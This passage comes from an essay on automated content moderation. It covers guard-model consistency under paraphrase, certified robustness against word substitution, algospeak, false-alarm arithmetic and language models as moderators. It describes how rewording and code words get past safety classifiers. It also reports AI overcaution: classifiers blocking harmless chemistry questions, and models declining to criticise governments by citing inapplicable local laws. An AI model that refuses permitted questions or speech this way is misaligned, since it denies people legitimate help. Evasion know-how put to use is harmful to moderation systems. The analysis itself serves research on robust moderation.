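On this measure, the average flip rate for answers the models called unsafe fell from 68% to 45%. That is a real improvement for a method that ran on a single graphics processor, but nearly half of the answers these models reject still have a paraphrase that they accept. For answers the models called safe, the flip rate rose in five of the six models. ShieldGemma became much more consistent but still judged fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

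The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar styles. The researchers had the answers reworded as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which were in the training data. Of 18 flip rates (six models, three bands), 14 fell and four rose, three of them for confidently safe answers. The larger Granite model's rate for such answers rose from 19% to 27%, so after training it was more likely to reject a safe answer reworded in some odd but harmless way.

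Bringing scores closer together doesn't always prevent a flip. In one Llama Guard example, a sentence about banning the Mexican flag from the United States scored 0.21, and the pirate version scored 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two versions were still on opposite sides of the threshold, with the original now above it.

The training also affected calibration, which is how well a model's scores match reality. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are safe. Pinneri and Louizos think consistency and calibration are closely connected, because calibration improved for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma without any training aimed at it. But it got worse for both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated before the training.

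### When the paraphrases aren't paraphrases

The study depends heavily on Qwen, which wrote the answers, reworded them and selected which rewordings to keep. The researchers tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Of the pairs that Qwen labelled as having the same meaning, people had rated 64% as very similar. Qwen missed 43% of the pairs that people had rated that highly. Accepting only its most confident answers raised that 64% share to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the very similar pairs.

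The share of false paraphrases in the study is probably lower than 36%, because a model that has just been told to preserve the meaning will usually do so, whereas most pairs in the check were different. But some got through. One published example treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, even though the second keeps out only people without permission. Llama Guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 after. The study presents this as an improvement, but a careful reader might want the two sentences to get different verdicts.

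Pinneri and Louizos point out that they tested natural variation in wording, not deliberate attacks. Someone who searches for a wording that gets past moderation should do better than software that rewords without looking at the scores, as the altered hate speech in Becker and colleagues' experiments did. The models they tested are also from 2024, and none reasons about a written policy, so newer guard models may be more consistent.

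### Small edits that change the verdict

Training a detector on paraphrases teaches it that texts with very different wording can need the same verdict. It doesn't teach the detector that nearly identical texts can need different verdicts, so a detector trained only on paraphrases might treat "Don't let anyone in" and "Let anyone in" as equivalent.

In *Disarming Strategic Text*, Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tried to teach the second lesson. They start with a text that breaks a rule. Several language models mark the passage that causes the violation, and the software uses only passages they agree on. A language model then rewrites only that passage so that the text complies with the policy. The software classifies the new text and keeps it only if the verdict has changed.

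On the forum that bans ticket resale, the original might be "Selling two tickets for Saturday, row F" and the rewrite "Lost two tickets for Saturday, row F". A detector trained only on ordinary posts could learn to treat "row F" as a sign of resale, because it appears mostly in sellers' posts. Once the training data contain both versions with opposite labels, "tickets", "Saturday" and "row F" no longer distinguish them, so the detector has to use the difference between "Selling" and "Lost".

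Meisheri and colleagues tested this on advertisements and toxic comments. The largest gain was 6.3 points in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Adding more rewrites helped only up to a point, and the best proportion differed from task to task. A plausible reason for the limit is that rewrites are harmless texts that look like violations, so a detector trained on too many of them might start to let real violations through.

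The last check could also discard some of the most useful examples. If the software that checks the rewrites itself relies on "row F", it would still classify "Lost two tickets for Saturday, row F" as a sale and reject the rewrite, even though the detector needed to learn from exactly that kind of text.

The method addresses a cause of inconsistency but doesn't measure consistency directly. A detector that no longer depends on "row F" should be harder to fool by changing that phrase. But if every rewrite replaces the word "selling", the detector may start to depend on that word instead, and it would then miss a seller who writes "rehoming two tickets".

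### Proving that no listed substitution works

Training can make a detector more consistent, but testing it on a few paraphrases can't rule out some other wording that changes the verdict. Certified robustness is an attempt to rule this out by proof. The researcher fixes a list S(w) of permitted alternatives for each word w. A text x is certified if every text made by swapping words in x for listed alternatives gets the same label as x.

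A proof has to cover all the versions of a text at once, because checking each one separately is impractical even for a short text. If ten words each have five alternatives, there are six choices for each word and 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions. GLiGuard, a guard model that takes 26 milliseconds per short text, would need 18 days to check them all.

**Interval bounds.** Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first models with such a proof for every combination of listed words. Their method tracks the lowest and highest values that each number inside the model could take.

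For example, a hypothetical detector assigns a value to each of three words in "The captain dies in the last scene", adds the values, subtracts 2, and flags the sentence if the result is above 0.

| Word | Listed alternatives | Value | Lowest value in the list | Highest value in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captain | skipper, commander | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| dies | perishes, expires | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
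| scene | shot, sequence | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The original sentence scores 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Checking the lowest possible score is enough to cover all 27 versions. That score is 0.2 + 1.4 + 0.7 − 2 = 0.3, which is above 0, so the detector flags every version.

A real model represents each word as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. The software finds the range of each number among a word's alternatives, from lowest to highest, then works out the ranges that could result from each stage of the model's calculations. The final range contains every score that the listed substitutions could produce. It usually contains many impossible scores too, because the lowest value of one number may come from "perishes" and the lowest value of the next from "expires", and no word has both. These errors build up from stage to stage, so the final range may include harmless scores, which makes the proof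 fail, even when the model would flag every actual version.

To make proofs succeed, Jia and colleagues trained their models to perform as well as possible in the worst case within the range. This interval training makes models less accurate on unaltered text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares several methods on small models. Interval training lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%. After programs replaced words to fool the models, its accuracy was still about 76%, while an ordinary model's fell to below 3%. On a harder task, sorting questions into ten topics, interval training lowered another model's accuracy on unaltered texts from 75% to 54%. The calculations are also slow and become impractical for large language models.

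*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which works without looking inside the model. The software makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each copy with listed alternatives, has the model classify every copy and takes a vote.

Two texts that differ only by listed substitutions produce many of the same random copies, so their votes can't be very different. Suppose 90% of a post's copies get the verdict "spoiler" and, given the lists, no permitted change to the post could alter that share by more than 30 points. Then at least 60% of the copies of any altered version would get the same verdict, so the vote would go the same way. The software samples the copies instead of trying all of them, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. The method needs only the model's verdicts, but a service that used it would have to classify every post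 many times. Ye and colleagues claimed the first useful certificates for a model as large as BERT.

### Newer results

Later work has tried to get the benefits of a proof with less computation. Bouri and Saoud's method limits how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. If M is the steepest possible slope and the input changes by δ, the output can't change by more than M|δ|. For example, if the slope is never more than 0.5 and a substitution moves a one-number embedding by 0.3, a score of 0.73 can't fall below 0.58. Training keeps the slopes small. On film reviews, BERT trained this way was 90.6% accurate against TextFooler, a well-known word-replacement program, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was no lower.

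Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. They bound the change in output by

M|δ| + ½T|δ|²,

where T is the largest possible curvature. They describe the resulting guarantee as tighter, but it can't be. M is already the steepest slope anywhere, so M|δ| alone is a valid limit, and adding a positive term only makes the limit looser. If the new method helps, it must be because the extra training makes the model smoother in practice.

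The results don't clearly show that the method gives the same verdict to texts with the same meaning. The headline figure is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on the topic task, 23.4 points better than Bouri and Saoud's earlier method. But this figure measures accuracy against only one word-replacement program. The texts counted as robust have not been proven so, and a different program might change verdicts that this one could not.

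The comparison with the earlier method is also doubtful. Bouri and colleagues tested the new method only on texts that the model had classified correctly before any alteration. Their figures for the earlier method are identical to those Bouri and Saoud published in 2025, which apparently came from a plain random sample of texts. The new model got only 63.3% of unaltered texts right, so its accuracy against the program over all texts would be about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57%, compared with 67% for the earlier method. The same adjustment puts the new method behind the earlier one in all twelve comparisons, across two tasks, two kinds of model and three programs.

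These experiments are evidence that training can make a classifier much less sensitive to listed synonyms, but they used film reviews and question topics, and most of the models were far smaller than a modern guard model. It is still unclear whether anyone can certify a detector that applies a moderation policy to real posts.

### Words outside the list

A certificate covers only the words on the list, and the person posting can choose others. In Bouri and Saoud's work, the list for each word contains at most its eight nearest neighbours among word embeddings. They acknowledge that most certified methods unrealistically assume the defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use. In their comparison, BERT with Ye and colleagues' random substitutions classified 93.5% of unaltered film reviews correctly but only 9.5% after TextFooler had altered them, slightly fewer than BERT with no defence.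 TextFooler chooses replacements by its own rules, so the certificate doesn't apply to them. Some of those replacements may also have changed the meaning, as Morris and colleagues found with programs of this kind.

A code word is a worse case, because it usually isn't near the original word. Suppose the film fans who say "takes up gardening" for "dies" shorten it to "gardens". That word has a value of 0 in the invented detector, so "The captain gardens in the last scene" gets 0.5 + 0 + 1.0 − 2 = −0.5 and goes through. The proof that the detector flags all 27 listed versions is still correct, but this sentence isn't one of them. The guarantee wouldn't cover "takes up gardening" even if it were on the list, because Bouri and Saoud's method covers only swaps of one word for another.

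One response is to limit how many words may change instead of which ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, use a form of smoothing that keeps s of a text's n words, chosen at random, and hides and refills the others. If someone has changed d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The changed words can then shift the vote by at most Δ. With two verdicts to choose from, the result is safe as long as the winning share minus Δ is above one half. (Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the refilled words are, which this example leaves out.)

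For a post of ten words and copies that keep two of them, Δ is 0.2 for one changed word, 0.38 for two and 0.53 for three. If 95% of the copies get the verdict "spoiler", the margin is 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57 with two changed words and 0.95 − 0.53 = 0.42 with three. The verdict would therefore stay the same after any two changes, but not necessarily after three.

In principle this covers code words, because the new words can be anything. But the reasoning depends on hidden words no longer having influence. Wang and colleagues refill the gaps with words similar in meaning to the hidden ones, so "gardens" might come back as "plants" and still affect the verdict. Earlier methods left the gaps blank, which avoids this problem but makes the copies much harder to classify. The software first shortens each text to its most informative words, and the guarantee applies to the shortened version.

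A guarantee that a detector's verdict will stay the same when any single word is replaced can force the detector to make mistakes. "Selling two tickets for Saturday, row F" and "Lost two tickets for Saturday, row F" differ by one word, but only the first breaks the rule. If the guarantee holds for the first, the detector must give the second the same verdict. Limiting replacements to a list of neighbouring words reduces the problem but does not remove it, because embeddings often place opposites close together. If "survives" is on the list for "dies", the detector must treat the two alike.

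The forum could add "gardens" to the list for "dies" once its moderators know the code. But the lowest possible total in the invented example would then be 0.2 + 0 + 0.7 − 2 = −1.1, and the proof would fail. To restore it, the forum would have to retrain the detector until it also flagged the sentence with "gardens". The detector would then flag that sentence even when a member meant it literally, about a film in which the captain retires and grows roses.

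## False alarms and innocent uses of coded words

A film forum raises a false alarm when it flags a post about a retired captain growing roses. The fifth premise of the argument for judging meaning is that a detector raises tolerably few false alarms. That is hard to achieve on a large service, because nearly all posts are harmless and many of them contain coded words.

### Why people write "unalive"

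Algospeak is the coded words people use on social media to avoid real or imagined automated filters. A well-known example is "unalive", which can mean to die or to kill. The blogger Anil Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, explains that people use it where the plain words bring a penalty, or where they believe they would be penalized and don't want to test it. He has also heard people say it aloud, where there is no filter to avoid.

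In August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported on Tanaya Narendra, an Indian doctor who teaches sexual health on Instagram. Two years earlier, Meta had told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't already follow it, and it had flagged a handful of her videos as sexual. She didn't want to spend time on appeals, so she changed her vocabulary. Her subtitles now spell "sex" as "seggs", and she uses childish names for parts of the body, although as a doctor she encourages people to use the correct ones. The newspaper gives only her side, and Meta may have reacted to her subject or her images rather than to particular words.

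Political speakers also censor themselves to avoid having their posts removed. Instagram removed two videos by Arpit Sharma, a commentator based in Ireland, after he criticised an Indian politician. During protests in July, he checked every script for anything that might get it taken down, stressed phrases such as "peaceful demonstration" and kept his hashtags generic. The comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends warned him that he could lose the video or the channel. False positive rates don't include videos that people were too worried to post.

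People who discuss suicide or abuse have further reasons to avoid plain words. Some want to reach others who need support without having their posts removed, and some find the plain words painful. Dash doesn't object to the second reason or to content warnings, but he points out that algospeak gets past the filters people set up for themselves. Someone who has muted "suicide" will still see posts that say "unalive". A personal filter that judged meaning could hide both, so whole-text detection would help some of the people whom surface moderation has pushed into using coded words.

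### Whether a changed word shows bad intent

Coded words invite suspicion because people usually disguise a word when they expect the plain one to cause trouble. Some are right to expect it, like the anti-vaccination groups on Facebook that renamed themselves as dinner parties to avoid the company's rules on misinformation. Sharma and colleagues treated disguise as sufficient grounds for action, since Anthropic's classifiers were to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. This might block a novelist inventing a language for her characters, but few people have an innocent need to talk to a chatbot in cipher.

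Many people have an innocent reason to write "seggs". Narendra is deliberately trying to get medical information past Meta's filter. Once a word has spread into everyday speech, the person using it may not be trying to avoid anything.

How much a coded word reveals depends on how often harmless posts contain it:

odds of harm after seeing the word = odds before × P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)

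Suppose one post in 1,000 is harmful, and coded words appear in 20% of harmful posts and 2% of harmless ones. In a million posts, 200 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones would contain coded words. A coded word would make a post about ten times as likely to be harmful, but 99% of the posts containing one would still be harmless. If coded words spread to 10% of harmless posts, finding one would only double the odds of harm. A code that almost nobody outside one group uses would be much stronger evidence.

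A service can reasonably treat a changed word as a reason to examine what the post means. But decoding the word won't help the doctor unless the detector also applies the rule correctly. If the detector ignores an exemption for medical education, it will flag her videos in either spelling, and she will have lost her workaround. A detector can decode well and still make this kind of mistake. In the HateCheck tests, Llama-3 handled odd spelling well but misjudged nearly all the counter-speech that quoted hate.

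### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a service receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

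where π is the share of posts that are harmful, r is the share of harmful posts that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless posts that it flags. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. At the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for hateful tweets, it would have a precision of about 21%.

The service could raise the threshold, run a second detector on the flagged posts, or have reviewers read them. The table uses invented rates for each option. The higher threshold lowers r to 70% and f to 0.1%. The second detector confirms 90% of the harmful posts it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers judge 95% of both kinds correctly.

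| What the service uses | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| One detector, higher threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Two detectors | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| One detector and a reviewer | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Two detectors and a reviewer | 770 | 25 | 97% |

With two detectors and a reviewer, nearly all removals are right, but 230 harmful posts stay up, compared with 100 when the service relies on the first detector alone. Having the reviewer read only the flagged posts that the second detector confirms also cuts reading time from about 91 hours to 11, at 30 seconds per post.

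These gains depend on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second might confirm half of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%. The service would then remove 4,995 harmless posts, and only 14% of its removals would be correct.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless posts are about sexual health and the detector flags 20% of them. Sexual health posts would then make up 1% of all posts but account for 2,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. The average user might never notice the detector, while someone like Narendra would have a post flagged every week.

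### False alarms on chemistry questions

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of unevenness in their chemical-weapons classifiers. On general traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. They wrongly flagged just 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder.

Ordinary users' questions about chemistry fell in between. In a sample of 1,000, the chatbot itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That additional 3.4% is about nine times the increase on general traffic, though the two samples came from different sources.

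The researchers attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical chemistry. Among classifiers that stopped the same share of attacks, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions. This gives some support to the fifth premise, because it suggests that a detector with a better understanding of a subject can flag fewer innocent questions about it without missing more attacks.

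Anthropic's choice of thresholds also mattered. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, which made it hard to attack but useless as a product. For the later version, they set limits on false alarms in advance, then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. One limit let the classifiers raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection. None of the limits applied specifically to chemistry, so thresholds that met all of them could still block a quarter of the hardest chemistry questions. A service could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group of users who often discuss a sensitive subject.

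The researchers also generated training examples from a list of harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry. Without these examples, the classifiers stopped far fewer attacks at an acceptable rate of false alarms. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid flagging it, which lets more attacks through.

Whether a false alarm rate is tolerable also depends on the harm being prevented. A student who can't get an answer about a reaction loses some time, and Anthropic can argue that this is justified to keep weapons instructions from someone else. A forum couldn't make that argument for blocking a quarter of its members' most detailed film reviews to stop spoilers.

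### What reviewers can and can't correct

The hypothetical reviewer's 95% accuracy is optimistic for someone applying a vague rule. Majumdar and colleagues often disagreed about the Bluesky posts that two models had classified differently. Those were hard cases, but flagged posts tend to include many of them. If the reviewer misjudged one in five of the posts flagged by the first detector, they would remove 720 posts correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so only 26% of removals would be right.

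More reviewers can make the outcome less dependent on one person's opinion, but a clearer rule would probably help more.

Reviewers and detectors may also mistake regional dialect for code, because both can give familiar words unfamiliar meanings. De Kock and colleagues' models had a related problem. Most of them mistook more ordinary words for a group's special vocabulary when given example posts. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a warning that biased data and opaque training could erase linguistic and cultural diversity. The concern is plausible, but the warning is not a measurement. A service would have to test each dialect separately, because an average false positive rate of 1% could conceal a rate of 10% for a dialect that appears in 2% of posts.

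### Language models as moderators

The Oversight Board is an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announced research into how platforms can use large language models for moderation while respecting free expression and reducing harm.

In a comment to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, says it expects language models to help platforms review more posts, explain decisions better and free human moderators for complex cases. It is less sure that they can interpret coded language, or humour and disclaimers used as cover. One of its examples is an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust and shows Hitler dancing at Auschwitz. The caption uses an everyday emoji to refer to Jews and might look harmless without the video. CyberWell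 wants human oversight and consistent treatment of accounts regardless of follower count.

Four of the Board's leaders had already responded to Meta's plans to use more advanced models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say these models could reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers some of the worst material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and they ask Meta for regular audits, independent oversight and published test results. The warning about coded language fits the results of Firoozfar and colleagues, whose best combination of model and guide still missed about a third of coded expressions.

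Dave Willner, who has worked on online safety for nearly two decades, is more optimistic. He co-founded Zentropi, which sells classifiers built from written policies. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that their main advantage is speed. Older classifiers learn from labelled examples, so changing a policy can mean weeks or months of relabelling. Zentropi's model reads the policy each time it judges a text, so an operator can change the rule by editing a document.

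He says that in about an hour he built a working detector for requests to undress real people in photographs. It covered indirect and coded requests but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. This illustrates well how a narrow rule can limit false alarms. It is poor evidence of accuracy, as he partly concedes, because he hadn't tested the detector on a second set of examples and expected it to do worse there. He also claims that his company's model matches GPT-4o, which was already old by then.

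Willner admits that the approach suits only rules that people can agree on, and that a rule against anything "creepy" may be too subjective for it. He also thinks its performance in other languages is hard to test. These limits rule out using it for much of what moderators find difficult, including the rudeness that Majumdar and colleagues disagreed about.

In *Bending the Rules* (2026), the legal scholars Renana Keydar and Noa Mor and two co-authors object that users can read Facebook's published policy on hate speech and still be unable to predict what a language model enforcing it will remove. Better accuracy wouldn't fix this. They distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A driver can check a rule in advance, but a standard leaves the decision to whoever enforces it. Facebook's policy became more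 like a set of rules over the years. But a language model that enforces it, they argue, behaves more like an official applying a standard, because it makes countless fine distinctions that nobody wrote down, which they call "rules by the millions".

Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest that written rules constrain models to some extent, since the models flagged far fewer posts when the policy was more detailed. But two models with the same policy still disagreed about "Kill it with fire!", and the policy's author could not have predicted from its text which verdict a model would reach. Human moderators are also unpredictable, so the objection is strongest when a platform claims that automation has made its decisions consistent.

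The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is concerned that many platforms rely on the same few models. Its *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* points out that most platforms adapt an existing language model instead of building one, so the developer's training choices affect moderation on all of them. If two platforms had independent detectors that each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless posts, both would block the same post in only 1 of 10,000 cases. If they used the same detector and threshold, both would block 1 in 100 harmless posts, and moving to another service would not help someone like Narendra. ECNL favours models that support human decisions over models that replace them.

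### Appeals and stated reasons

An appeal can correct a false alarm only if someone looks at the case afresh. If the service sends the same text back to the same detector, it will normally get the same verdict. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes a television interview that someone altered to ridicule a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. According to the Board, Meta automatically closed both a user's report about the video and the appeal that followed. Meta removed the video only after the Board got involved. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* describes another case in which one user appealed and no report reached a human reviewer. Both cases concern harm that Meta missed, but closing appeals automatically would also fail people whose posts Meta had wrongly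 removed.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often a detector is wrong, because many people, like Narendra, change their wording instead of appealing. Suppose a service automatically removes all 10,890 posts that the first detector flagged, and 5% of the people with harmless posts appeal. Even if all the appeals succeed, the service will reverse only about 500 removals, or under 5% of the total, although 92% were wrong. To estimate the real rate, it would have to review a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody contested.

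People also need to know what they are accused of. X suspended the account of the Indian actor Sushant Singh in 2021 and restored it four days later. He told the Hindustan Times that he received no notice and still doesn't know who ordered the suspension or why. He has since stopped engaging on social media. With a stated reason, he could have contested the decision, or at least avoided repeating whatever caused it.

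A common argument against giving reasons is that they help people evade the filter. This is a serious problem for surface moderation, because "your post contains the word 'dies'" shows the member which word to replace. "Your post reveals the ending" is much less help, since the honest way to comply is to stop revealing the ending. A determined member could still try other wordings, and the label flip rates that Pinneri and Louizos measured suggest that some would work. Language models can write such explanations cheaply, though a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

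The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards quoted by EFF, call for companies to remove content automatically only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the process, and to give users clear ways to get help. The principles don't specify how accurate the process must be, but a detector whose flags are wrong 92% of the time could hardly meet any reasonable threshold. It could still help choose which posts a person should read.

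### When the rule is the problem

A model that can apply any written rule can also apply an unjust one. People on Chinese social media replace Xi Jinping's name with similar-sounding words because plain criticism of him is dangerous or impossible to post. Filters that look for particular words can miss these posts, but a detector that judged meaning could catch them.

Such a censor also has little reason to care about the fifth premise. If a government wants to suppress 1,000 critical posts and its software also removes 9,990 harmless ones, the wrongful removals harm other people and may discourage further criticism. The Hindustan Times describes a milder form of this pressure in India, where the law lets the government order platforms to block content to protect national security or public order. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, notes that Indian courts have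 accepted that vague speech laws lead people to censor themselves.

Political pressure could also affect a model without any government giving an order. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression, and more likely to advise people not to protest against them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* adds that the models often cited local laws as a reason for refusing, although the researchers sent their requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, called this "extended censorship by proxy".

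The study measured what models would write, and a model that declines to write a criticism might still judge someone else's fairly. Researchers could check this by giving a moderation model the same criticism many times and changing only the name of the government, much as Hartmann and colleagues did with the names of minority groups.
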